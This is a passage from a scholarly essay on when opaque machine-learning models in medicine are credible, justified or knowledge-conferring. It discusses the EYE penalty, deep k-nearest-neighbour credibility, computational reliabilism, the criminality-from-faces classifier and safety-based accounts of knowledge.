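To produce such models, they propose a penalty called EYE, short for "expert yielded estimates". Let u be the sum of the absolute weights on the unlisted features. Let k be the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the listed features. The penalty is

u + √(u² + k²)

If the experts have listed antibiotics but not blue lids, and the two features need a combined weight of 2, the penalty is:

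- 0 + √(0 + 4) = 2 with all the weight on antibiotics;
- 1 + √(1 + 1) ≈ 2.41 with the weight split equally;
- 2 + √(4 + 0) = 4 with all the weight on blue lids.

The algorithm therefore puts all the weight on antibiotics. If the experts had listed both features, the penalty would be √2 ≈ 1.41 for splitting the weight equally and 2 for putting it all on one feature, so the model would weight both equally.

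A simpler penalty would add the squared weights on listed features to the absolute weights on unlisted ones. Wang and colleagues rejected this because the balance between the two parts changes with the size of the weights. One version is u + k²/2, where k is the weight on antibiotics (listed) and u is the weight on blue lids (unlisted). A combined weight of 1 goes entirely to antibiotics, but any further weight goes to blue lids, because beyond that point k²/2 grows faster than u. A combined weight of 3 would be 1 on antibiotics and 2 on blue lids. Doubling every weight doubles the EYE penalty, so its preference for listed features is the same at every size. The researchers also made this preference only just strong enough to select the listed feature, to limit the damage if the experts were wrong.

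The first test of EYE used simulated data in which the experts' lists were unrelated to which groups of features mattered. Of the six penalties compared, EYE came closest to the intended structure, and its average AUC of 0.90 was about the same as the others'.

They then predicted which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that often spreads in hospitals. The records covered 143,602 adult stays at a large American hospital, and about 1 per cent of the patients caught the infection. The researchers trained their models on the earlier years and tested them on the most recent year. Of the 4,739 features, 264 corresponded to risk factors that specialists had identified from the medical literature.

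A second experiment used records from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict which of 4,000 patients would die in hospital. The data had 130 features, and the expert list consisted of age and the 15 features based on an established score for severity of illness.

To measure agreement with the experts, the researchers ranked the features by the size of their weights and calculated the average precision, which is 1 if every feature on the experts' list ranks above every unlisted one. A random ranking would score about 0.06 for the infection and 0.15 for intensive care. The weighted LASSO in this comparison also used the experts' list, penalising unlisted features up to three times as heavily as listed ones.

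| Model | Infection: agreement | Infection: AUC | Intensive care: agreement | Intensive care: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| Weighted LASSO | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Listed features only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

EYE's agreement score was about six times the next best penalty's for the infection and more than twice the next best for intensive care. Its AUC was below the highest in each experiment, by 0.015 and 0.008, and Wang and colleagues regard its performance as comparable. Part of its lead on the infection arose because the other methods ranked the known risk factors lower than a random ranking would have. EYE's score was between three and four times that of a random ranking.

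The model that used only the listed features agreed perfectly with the experts but predicted the infection little better than chance. Agreement with experts therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, which is why the definition needs its second condition.

The shuffled list imitated experts who had named features at random. For the infection, agreement fell sharply but the AUC barely changed, so the bad list did little harm. For intensive care, agreement stayed high, and the researchers suggest this was because the listed and unlisted features were so highly correlated that either set could predict deaths. They do not make clear whether 0.589 measures agreement with the real list or the shuffled one. If it is the shuffled list, EYE produced a model that agreed closely with a list containing no knowledge. If it is the real list, the model agreed with the experts almost as closely without their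 list as with it. Either way, a high agreement score is weak evidence that expert knowledge improved the model.

Wang and colleagues expect doctors to be more willing to adopt a credible model. They also suggest that known risk factors may still predict well when other correlations no longer hold. They tested neither claim. No doctors used the models, and the test patients came from the same sources as the training patients, so the experiments don't show whether agreement with experts predicts success in practice.

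The definition also ignores the direction of each effect. The experts list which features matter without saying whether they raise or lower the risk, and the agreement score uses only the size of each weight. If experts had listed asthma as important in Lipton's pneumonia example, a linear model that gave it a large weight in the misleading direction would have scored well for agreement, even though a doctor who read the model would probably have noticed the mistake.

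### Support from past cases

A doctor usually has to decide about one patient, and even a good model can be applied to a patient unlike any in its training data. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) call an individual classification credible only if evidence from the training data supports it.

The probabilities that a neural network usually returns do not measure this support. They have to add up to 100 per cent, so a Covid-19 detector given a photograph of a cat must still divide 100 per cent between "Covid-19" and "no Covid-19", and it may give 99 per cent to one of them. Small deliberate changes to an image can also make a network give the wrong label a higher probability than it gave the right label before the change.

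Papernot and McDaniel instead compare each new case with the training cases, using the network's layers. Each layer turns an image into a set of numbers. At each layer, their method finds the training images with the most similar numbers, called the nearest neighbours, and checks their labels. The more neighbours have a different label from the prediction, the weaker its support. The researchers set aside some labelled cases, called calibration cases, to determine how many differing labels are unusual. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction.

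Suppose a detector has four layers and the method finds 75 neighbours at each, which gives it 300 labels to check. For a new X-ray, 180 of the labels are "Covid-19" and 120 are "no Covid-19". The hospital has 1,000 calibration cases, and the method scores each possible answer:

- If the answer is "Covid-19", 120 neighbours disagree with it. Only 50 calibration cases had at least 120 neighbours that disagreed with their true label, so the score is 50/1,000 = 0.05.
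- If the answer is "no Covid-19", 180 neighbours disagree with it. Only 10 calibration cases had at least that many, so the score is 10/1,000 = 0.01.

The method predicts Covid-19 because that label has the higher score. The prediction's credibility is that score, 0.05, and its confidence is 1 minus the score of the next best label, or 0.99.

A prediction can have high confidence and low credibility. The confidence of 0.99 means that the past cases give very little support to "no Covid-19", and the credibility of 0.05 means that they give little support to "Covid-19" either. The method predicts "Covid-19" only because the alternative has even less support. Papernot and McDaniel describe confidence as the likelihood that a prediction is correct given the training set, but a confidence of 0.99 does not mean that 99 out of 100 such patients have Covid-19.

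If new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases, no more than about 5 per cent of them should have a credibility of 0.05 or less. The hospital could send all such cases to a radiologist and know roughly how much extra work to expect. If the share rose well above 5 per cent, the hospital would have reason to suspect that its patients or equipment had changed. The radiologist could not tell from a low score whether a particular X-ray was ambiguous, altered or unlike the training images.

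In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, credibility was below 10 per cent for images that they had transformed geometrically or that belonged to none of the training categories, while an ordinary network's probabilities for such images were between 20 and 50 per cent. However, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found that the credibility score could not reliably flag deliberately manipulated images without significantly reducing accuracy on clean ones.

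Calculating the network's credibility score requires access to its layers but no understanding of how it works. Papernot and McDaniel also treat the neighbours as explanations, because a doctor can look at the past X-rays that the network represents most similarly to the new one.

However, the network may measure similarity by the wrong features. A Covid-19 detector that relied on the letters in the corner of X-rays would probably place images with the same style of lettering close together. If a healthy patient's X-ray had the style common in positive images, most of its neighbours would be positive, and the false prediction would appear well supported. Calibration cases from the same collections would not help, because the letters would match the diagnosis in those too. Although a low score is a reason to check a prediction, a high score does not rule out that the network relies on a shortcut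 present throughout the training data.

### One hospital, four verdicts

D'Amour and colleagues use "credible" in a fourth sense. They call a model credible if it has learned the structure that its use requires, not just whatever raises its score on held-out data. They look for evidence of this in stress tests and do not require interpretability.

A hypothetical hospital uses a linear model to predict which patients will catch a gut infection. It trained the model on its own records and tested it on the following year's, and the model predicted as well as any alternative. The model's largest weights are on antibiotics, age and previous infections, all of which experts had listed as important. It also has a smaller weight on the patient's ward number, which the experts did not list and which correlates little with the listed features. Next month the hospital will rearrange its wards, so the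 same numbers will refer to different rooms and kinds of patient. The hospital plans to let the model decide, without other evidence, which patients can safely share a room.

The model is credible by Wang and colleagues' definition because it gives weight to the known risk factors and predicts as well as its rivals. Using the ward number does not make it less credible, because their structure condition favours listed features only over unlisted features correlated with them.

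The FDA wrote its draft for drug regulation, but its reasoning applies here too. The model's influence is high, and so is the consequence of a mistake, since a wrong prediction could expose other patients to a dangerous infection. A test on records from before the rearrangement is poor evidence of how the model will perform afterwards, so the model is not yet credible for this use. It might be credible for deciding which rooms the cleaners visit first, if they clean every room the same day.

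By D'Amour and colleagues' definition, a credible model for this hospital must not depend on what a ward number used to mean. The hospital can test this by changing the ward numbers in old records and checking how much the predicted risks change. They will change somewhat, because the model gives the ward number some weight. If they change enough to alter decisions about rooms, the model is not credible. Anyone could learn of this dependence by reading the model's weights, but the hospital would need the test if the model were a neural network.

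Papernot and McDaniel's score applies to each patient separately. They designed it for neural networks, but the hospital could adapt it by looking for past patients with similar records. Most predictions would probably have good support. If a patient was taking a combination of drugs that was rare in the records, the most similar past patients might have had mixed outcomes, and the prediction could have low credibility. The score would probably not reveal the problem with the wards, because a patient in the new ward 12 would have a record much like those from the old ward 12, and the past cases would seem to support a prediction that no longer made sense.

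Suppose the hospital replaces the linear model with a neural network that ignores ward numbers, and that this network has predicted infections accurately at several other hospitals before and after they rearranged their wards. Nobody can say how it combines the other features, so it isn't credible by Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires interpretability. With enough evidence of the right kind, the network could still satisfy both the FDA and D'Amour and colleagues, and past cases could strongly support many of its individual predictions.

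Some of these disagreements disappear once people say whether they are judging a model for a particular use or a single prediction. A model can be credible for one use but not another, and even a credible model can make a prediction with little support. The disagreement about the neural network remains. Wang and colleagues require a credible model to have reasons that an expert could recognise, even if another model predicts just as well without them. Under the FDA's definition, a model's reasons matter only as evidence of how well it will perform.

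## Justification: whether a reliable but opaque model is enough

Suppose a neural network has passed every test hospital staff could think of, and rates a patient as unlikely to catch an infection. Nobody can explain how it reached this rating. If a doctor believes the rating, she will probably be right, but philosophers disagree about whether she is entitled to believe it.

### Two accounts of justification

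The dispute grew out of work on computer simulations, which often take too many steps for anyone to check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat those steps as an argument for the result. If people had to check every step before believing the result, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a large simulation. Durán and Formanek therefore look for justification outside the computation. Their theory, computational reliabilism, relies on tests against known solutions and experiments, checks that a result is not an accident of the model's assumptions, the past successes and failures of similar programs, and expert judgement.

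Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts it with a view he calls transparency. Slightly simplified, his definitions are:

- On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and the person has reason to believe that account.
- On computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A reliable system gives correct outputs most of the time, and people must have designed, coded, used and maintained it in line with a range of "reliability indicators".

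Durán's "most of the time" refers to how the system would perform over an appropriate range of cases, not just its past record. He therefore faces the generality problem of how to choose that range.

The network gave one patient a 55 per cent risk of returning to hospital. On the transparency view, the hospital could justify believing that figure by working out how much the patient's age, past admissions and heart failure each contributed to it, provided the hospital had reason to think this breakdown was correct. A reliabilist would ask how the hospital had tested the network and whether this patient resembled the patients in the tests.

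Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explainable AI is meant to help people assess whether a decision is justified. But Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that an explanation often just moves the problem of opacity to the program that produces it. Suppose a second program lists a mole's size, shape and colour as the features a skin-cancer classifier relied on. The second program may be opaque too, and it may have missed something important. A third program that explained the second would raise the same doubt.

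This is a good objection to trusting an explanation just because it looks clear, but it does not apply to a model simple enough to read directly, such as the linear score for hospital readmissions. Researchers can also stop the regress by testing the second program on models whose workings they already know. They would then trust the explanation because its method was reliable, so someone who holds the transparency view may need some reliabilism to satisfy its second condition. Graff's *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* rejects the common suggestion that explanation methods reveal a model's reasons for its classifications.

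### Relying on what nobody can explain

Doctors already rely on treatments they do not fully understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Theories about why a treatment works have also often been wrong. London concludes that carefully testing a model's accuracy matters more than explaining how the model works.

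His comparison works best for models that have been tested in something like a drug trial, which measures what happens to patients. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk could do well on a held-out test, but a trial in which hospitals acted on its predictions might reveal the harm.

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying beliefs or avoiding discrimination, and that they can often achieve those aims without it. For instance, a bank can look for discrimination by comparing its model's errors across groups of customers.

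Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), considers scientists who use a network to suggest hypotheses and then test them by ordinary methods. The tests justify what the scientists come to believe, so the network's opacity does not matter. This defence does not cover a hospital that acts on a prediction before anyone can check it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite Duede for the broader point that opacity is irrelevant when developers infer a model's reliability from a sample of test cases. That is correct about the statistical inference, but developers who know what the model responds to can still anticipate changes that the test cases did not cover.

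### Three kinds of indicator

Durán illustrates his indicators with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for promising drugs. Early in the pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson used it to look for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and the system identified baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis.

The first kind of indicator is technical performance. Developers of a program that predicts how a disease will progress can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Past failures are also indicators. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses after its makers had tested the software poorly, written cryptic error messages and left out backup safety mechanisms. Durán treats each of these faults as a sign of unreliability.

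The second kind is scientific practice, which covers how far a system incorporates expert knowledge and accepted theory. BenevolentAI stores known relationships among diseases, genes and drugs in a network called a knowledge graph. The graph linked baricitinib to proteins that help the virus enter cells and to others involved in inflammation. Durán imagines a rival system, BenevolentAI\*, that recommends a drug from patterns in data alone. He argues that researchers should not take its recommendation at face value, but could come to believe it after relating it to medical knowledge and running clinical trials.

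The third kind is social and includes debate among specialists and attempts to replicate results. After Richardson's team published its suggestion, critics warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, especially in people with poor immunity. The team largely accepted the concern, and research on the drug continued. According to Durán, the debate helped settle how much evidence the system's outputs needed and which errors people could tolerate.

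Durán gives no formula for combining the indicators. Their importance depends on how the model is used, they can conflict, and better ones may replace them. Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model is reliable. Durán accepts that these problems are unsolved, but he thinks any realistic account of scientific judgement will be about this complicated.

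### The criminality classifier

Durán's main test case is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men and labelled 730 of them criminal. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which Durán interprets as a success rate of about 95 per cent. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) quotes a passage from Wu and Zhang's paper that gives the network's accuracy as 89.51 per cent, but the difference does not affect Durán's argument.

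Wu and Zhang checked for overfitting, which occurs when a model learns chance patterns in its training data, by giving the photographs random labels and training the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), they cite this as evidence that the original result was real. But random labels remove every connection between the photographs and the labels, including irrelevant ones, so accuracy would also have fallen if the original network had learned to recognise where a photograph came from.

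That was a serious possibility. The police had supplied or published the photographs of the men labelled criminal, while the others came from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as law firms. Bowyer and colleagues point out that any difference between the two sources would match the labels perfectly, much as it did for the Covid-19 detectors. Wu and Zhang say they cropped the pictures to the face and tried to rule out differences between cameras. But they admit they could not control for social class, and they expect their classifiers would have done worse if they had.

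Durán argues that nobody would be justified in believing the network's verdicts, however accurate it was. Accurate predictions can come from a false theory, as they did with Ptolemy's model of the planets, and developers can raise a score by choosing the right data and settings. He also objects that the network's two categories have no connection to research on crime or to the laws that define it, and he calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis".

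He thinks transparency does no better. Wu and Zhang might identify the facial measurements and calculations that produced a verdict, but he argues that using those calculations to justify the verdict would be circular.

This is a problem for Durán's definition of transparency, but not for every view that requires transparency. His definition requires a correct account of how the algorithm reached its output, but doesn't require that the algorithm's method be a good way to reach a true answer. Someone who learned that the network had responded to the curve of a man's lip would satisfy the definition and also have an excellent reason to reject the verdict. A better version would require the features in the explanation to be good evidence for the output. On that version, the explanation about the lip would be an undercutting defeater. Durán nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that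 a defender of post hoc explanation could argue that the algorithm ignored everything scientifically relevant.

A reliabilist can also reject most of the verdicts without a theory of crime. Wu and Zhang did the calculation themselves to calm their critics. They assumed that 0.36 per cent of people are criminals, and that the network flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 men:

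- 360 would be criminals, and the network would flag about 320 of them;
- 99,640 would not be criminals, and the network would flag about 6,975 of them.

Only about 4.4 per cent of the flagged men would be criminals. A person who believed the network whenever it flagged someone would therefore nearly always be wrong, even though it classified almost 90 per cent of the original photographs correctly. Wu and Zhang say they strongly oppose any practical use of their method.

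The share of positive verdicts that are correct depends on how common criminals are in the group being judged. If half the men were criminals, about 93 per cent of the positive verdicts would be correct at the same error rates. Suppose also that these rates stayed the same after someone removed every difference between the sources of the photographs. A simple reliabilist would then have to say that the verdicts were justified within that group. Durán would still disagree, because he requires a system to satisfy his indicators as well as be right most of the time.

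The simple reliabilist could reply that the score does not measure criminality. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one person: before he has thought of committing a crime, after he has decided to, after the crime, in prison and after his release. They argue that no way of labelling the pictures makes sense. The original labels recorded what courts and police had decided, and 330 of the men were wanted suspects. Wu and Zhang concede that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight". At best, the network predicted whom the authorities would pursue. Durán is right that knowledge of crime matters, because without it nobody could tell what the 89.51 per cent measured.

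### Whether the model's workings come back in

Computational reliabilism's second kind of indicator is whether an algorithm incorporates accepted knowledge. It is hard to see how anyone could judge this while ignoring the algorithm's contents, yet computational reliabilism is supposed to work without revealing the algorithm's internal mechanisms.

Reviewers can find part of the answer without examining the model's internals. They can read how the developers defined their labels and chose their data, which was enough to find the main faults in the criminality classifier. They can also inspect BenevolentAI's knowledge graph, because people designed it to represent known relationships.

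An ordinary neural network is harder to assess, because it may not use the knowledge that went into its design. The Covid-19 detectors would have done fairly well on the second indicator if it concerns only the design, since they had a medically meaningful label and a chest X-ray is a sensible place to look for signs of the disease. But if the indicator concerns what the trained network responds to, someone has to test that, for example by swapping the letters on the X-rays. Such an experiment partly explains how the network reaches its outputs, without requiring anyone to read its parameters.

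Durán and Jongsma had already allowed for this when they suggested adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators. They call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. That is hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same paper, that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. More plausibly, an explanation is one source of evidence among several, and it matters most when the tests leave a specific doubt.

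### Three challenges from Alvarado

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) sets out three problems for the theory. One is how the indicators justify belief in a model's outputs. Expert developers and good documentation are reassuring, but it is not obvious how they give us a reason to believe a particular prediction. For example, any indicator based on how people had made one of D'Amour and colleagues' ten eye-disease networks would apply equally to all ten, yet the networks performed differently with a new type of camera.

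Durán's reply to this kind of worry is that no single indicator guarantees reliability. He compares an algorithm to a microscope, whose images we trust because of the optical laws behind its design, the skill of its users and the scientists who can check their claims. But he does not explain how the indicators confer reliability. His reply is convincing for tests of the finished model, which provide direct evidence about its outputs and could have distinguished the ten networks. Expertise and debate provide less direct support, mainly by making it more likely that someone ran the right tests and reported them honestly.

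Alvarado also objects that an artefact's reliability depends on its internal features. A mercury thermometer is reliable because mercury expands steadily as it warms. Its record of correct readings is evidence that it is reliable but does not make it reliable.

A reliabilist can accept the point and distinguish what makes the thermometer reliable from what justifies believing that it is. People can justify that belief by comparing it with other thermometers, even if they know nothing about mercury. Durán's definition blurs the distinction by making the indicators part of what it takes to be reliable. Taken literally, it implies that a carelessly built model would be unreliable even if it always gave the right answer. Internal features still matter when conditions change. Someone who knows that the thermometer contains mercury can predict that it will fail below about −39 °C, where mercury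 freezes, but a thousand correct readings taken in summer would not show this.

The third challenge is that opacity can hide errors. Alvarado's earlier paper, *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), argues that some opacity does not come from users' limitations, so training users better would not remove it. Even ordinary software can be impossible to check completely. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁶⁰ possible paths, or about a billion billion, and testing a million of them every second would take more than 36,000 years. In a neural network, an error may also be spread across many parameters, with no faulty line of code for a programmer to find.

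Durán and Formanek cite John Symons and Jack Horner, who agree that nobody could test every path through a large program but think people can still trust its results. Justification does not require certainty, which is a fair answer to someone who demands proof that a model contains no errors. It is less helpful to a hospital that wants to know whether the model has a serious error its tests could not have caught. An explanation might reveal such an error, but it could also miss it.

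### Being justified and being able to show it

Reliabilists hold that a person can be justified in a belief without being able to say why. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, use an example from Richard Feldman in which a novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert is justified because she can reliably recognise birds, even though she could not describe the mental processes involved. Smart and colleagues say the same of a well-trained network that classifies birds. They suggest that people who use such models are already reliabilists, whether they realise it or not.

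Many philosophers think that reliability without any evidence of it is not enough to justify a belief. In an example from Laurence BonJour, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. One day he comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. He seems irrational to most people. The birdwatcher seems different partly because she knows that she has been right before.

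Durán's statements leave some doubt about which position he holds. His 2026 chapter defines an output as justified if a reliable system produced it. In a 2023 manuscript, he writes that we have justification "when we have identified the appropriate reliability indicators". Suppose two hospitals use the same reliable network on similar patients, but one studied the test results before using it and the other never looked at any evidence of its reliability. Doctors at both hospitals are justified under the 2026 definition, but only the first hospital has identified the reliability indicators.

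A reliabilist can answer that a person can be justified without being able to show it, so a doctor at the second hospital might have a justified belief that she cannot defend to a colleague. This answer is coherent, but it does not help anyone decide whether to buy a network, because a buyer cannot act on reliability that nobody has established. Credibility, as the FDA defines it, also requires evidence that others can examine. The stronger 2023 condition is therefore the better guide for these purposes, although the model's user need not have collected the evidence herself.

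Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists cannot rely on an opaque AI system in the way they rely on colleagues and instruments. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they trust them and can hold them responsible for fraud or carelessness. They can also depend on an instrument they do not understand if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. No one understands an opaque AI system in this way, and the system cannot take responsibility itself.

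*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) responds that human minds are opaque too. Scientists cannot accurately describe every mental process behind their conclusions. If their colleagues needed such an account, they could not properly evaluate human work either, and Peters asks why opacity should be a special problem for AI if they do not need one. His argument shows that science cannot require complete transparency. It mostly does not address Koskinen's point about responsibility, but a named team can take responsibility for how it tested a network and for the decision to use it, even if no member can explain the network's calculations.

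### From believing a prediction to acting on it

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output without an explanation (epistemic justification), but deny that it can justify acting on that output (moral justification). Their example is COMPAS, an American risk score that courts and parole boards use to help decide whether to release people. Even if COMPAS is reliable, someone who stays in prison because of a high score cannot argue with it or tell it about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues say people must be able to contest such decisions and hold someone accountable for them, and they recommend a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model.

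It is unclear how much of this problem comes from opacity. A linear score that anyone can read also cannot account for circumstances its designers left out, and it too bases its predictions on group averages. Prisoners could use it to see how much a wrongly recorded arrest had raised their predicted risk, which could help them contest a decision. But if a court disclosed the inputs to an opaque model, they could find and dispute the mistaken record there as well. In either case, they would still need the right to contest the decision and someone with the authority to change it.

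Durán and Jongsma also argue that a reliable output does not determine what to do. They imagine an algorithm that correctly identifies a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would also want to be safe, but would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby might never become infected. Explaining the algorithm would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how to weigh the risk of infection against the risk of side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for acting on an output, and that doctors must still exercise judgement and discuss the options with patients.

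*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that people should be able to explain high-risk decisions, but that they can do so even with help from an opaque model if it has the right role. The paper advises against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check outputs. For example, a doctor who treated a patient only because of a network's warning could not explain the treatment. If the warning instead led the doctor to examine the patient, the doctor could explain the treatment by what the examination found.

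The person a decision affects is in a different position from the doctor or judge. Huang and Grote argue that ordinary people cannot reasonably be expected to assess a model's reliability, because this takes statistical and technical expertise. Developers and institutions have to show that the model is reliable, using evidence produced by experts, and the public is entitled to assurance that this evidence exists and meets proper standards. But a reliable model can still treat one person wrongly, and the person contesting the decision has to find the error. People therefore also need information they can use to demand a review of a decision about them. Huang and Grote call this contestability.

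Counterfactual explanations, which describe how the output would change if the input were different, seem well suited to this. Researchers can generate them by querying a model, without looking inside it. Suppose an automated system rejects a job applicant named Kenji but would have accepted him with one more year of experience. Knowing this might help him with his next application. If the system would also have accepted him had he been white, he has grounds to contest the decision. Huang and Grote say he should be able to use this second counterfactual even if the first involves a smaller change, because people can reasonably disagree about which changes are small.

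The company might prefer to tell him only about the first. He would also need to know about combinations of features, since a system might reject a white woman and a black man but accept a white man with the same record. If the company is forbidden to use two features, and each has one alternative value, there are three combinations to check. With ten such features there are 1,023. Counterfactuals are also inefficient for finding other kinds of mistake, such as errors in the data. Huang and Grote propose letting people choose a limited number of counterfactuals to test, so that the company does not decide which ones they see.

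## Knowledge: being right for the right reasons

A person can have a good reason for a belief and be right only by luck. Philosophers usually deny that such a belief is knowledge. Some argue that people who rely on an accurate but opaque model are in this position, so that even a justified belief in its output may not be good enough.

### Stopped clocks and blue buses

On one well-known analysis, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, twentieth-century philosophers first spelled out this analysis in order to attack it. Edmund Gettier published the most famous counterexamples in 1963, but Bertrand Russell had already described a simpler one. A woman looks at a clock that reads 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly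 twelve hours earlier. Her belief is justified as well as true, because clocks are usually accurate, but she does not know the time, and she would have been wrong if she had looked a minute later.

Vandenburgh asks whether a model can put its users in the same position. He imagines a Covid-19 detector that is highly accurate in practice even though it relies partly on the space above a patient's shoulders. When a doctor accepts a correct diagnosis from it, the doctor is right partly because of how the patient happened to stand. The comparison is imperfect, because reading a clock is a good method that occasionally fails through bad luck, whereas the detector depends on luck every time.

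He suggests that some models are more like purely statistical evidence. Suppose a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. Someone who always blamed the largest company would usually be right. Civil courts often ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false, and 80 per cent easily meets that standard. Yet it seems wrong to hold the company liable, because the evidence has nothing to do with this particular crash.

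Background statistics can also give a useless model a high score. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is 98 per cent accurate. Compare it with a detector that catches 90 per cent of the cases and correctly clears 98 per cent of the healthy patients. Among 10,000 patients:

- the program misses all 200 cases, so it makes 200 errors;
- the detector misses 20 cases and wrongly flags 196 healthy patients, so it makes 216 errors.

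The program is slightly more accurate, although it never examines anybody. A reliabilist can easily reject it by asking how well it detects the disease or ranks patients by risk. But although the program is right about each healthy patient, it would have told her the same thing if she had been ill. Vandenburgh worries that more sophisticated models may have a less obvious version of this fault, because developers usually train them for accuracy, regardless of which features produce it. He accepts that such training can sometimes lead a model to the right features.

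### Vandenburgh's argument

His argument has four premises:

1. To trust a model is to treat its output as sufficient for belief.
2. People should believe something only if they are in a position to know it.
3. A person knows something only if her belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false.
4. If a model relies on the wrong features, beliefs based on its outputs are unsafe.

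He concludes that a model of this kind is untrustworthy, even if it is reliable.

The first premise limits the argument to people who simply accept a model's output. A doctor who treats the model's diagnosis as one piece of evidence among several does not trust the model in this sense. Vandenburgh also sets aside the moral side of trust, such as confidence in another person's goodwill.

He supports the second premise by returning to the bus company. A court that knew only the 80 per cent figure should keep looking for witnesses and should not punish the company. A common explanation is that people need knowledge before they stop inquiring or act. If so, a hospital that treats patients based on a model's prediction, without further tests, needs to know that the prediction is right.

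The third premise comes from the philosophers Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa. They call the ways things could have gone possible worlds, and a world is nearby if it is relevantly similar to the actual one. Roughly, a belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby worlds where the person holds it. The woman's belief about the time is unsafe because she could easily have looked at the stopped clock at 8:15. The belief about the bus is unsafe because another company's bus could easily have caused the crash.

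The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that Williamson, Sosa and Pritchard disagree about how much error the condition should allow. Williamson's condition and Sosa's early version rule out false belief in any nearby possible world. Pritchard allows a few false beliefs, as long as none occurs in a very close world. He bases this on an analysis of luck in which a sniper's target is luckier if the bullet misses by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre.

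### What counts as a nearby case

The fourth premise depends on which cases are close to the one the model actually received. Vandenburgh shows that, for images, the average difference between pixels can overstate or understate how close two cases are. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to the left, which would have changed many pixels. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the model would have received the same pixels as it did from the Covid patient, but a great deal else would have had to be different.

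He suggests that a possibility may count as nearby when it is probable enough. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of patients with Covid-19, 90 per cent of patients with SARS, a related disease, and nobody else. At a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, about 1 per cent of the flagged patients would have SARS. At a hospital with 100 Covid patients and 50 SARS patients, a third of them would. If the threshold for counting as nearby is 5 per cent, a doctor at the first hospital can know that a flagged patient has Covid-19, but a doctor at the second cannot, even when the diagnosis is correct.

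The second doctor resembles a driver in an example from Alvin Goldman. The driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. He correctly believes it is a barn, and his eyesight is good, but he could easily have been looking at a fake.

Safety therefore depends on where people use a model as well as on the model itself. Researchers have changed an image classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, but Vandenburgh argues that people can still gain knowledge from the classifier where nobody is likely to tamper with the images. Similarly, people can know they are looking at a zebra even though a painted mule might fool them. A hospital could make its beliefs safer by securing its records, without changing the model. A company that analyses social media posts has less control over its inputs.

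However, the probability threshold causes a problem. If only possibilities above 5 per cent count as nearby, beliefs based on the program above are safe, because a patient it calls healthy has a 2 per cent chance of being ill. Lowering the threshold to 1 per cent would make them unsafe, but the same problem would arise with a disease that affected one patient in 1,000. The threshold also makes safety similar to local reliability. A reliabilist who measured the detector's performance at the hospital with 50 SARS patients would reject it too, because a third of its positive diagnoses there are wrong.

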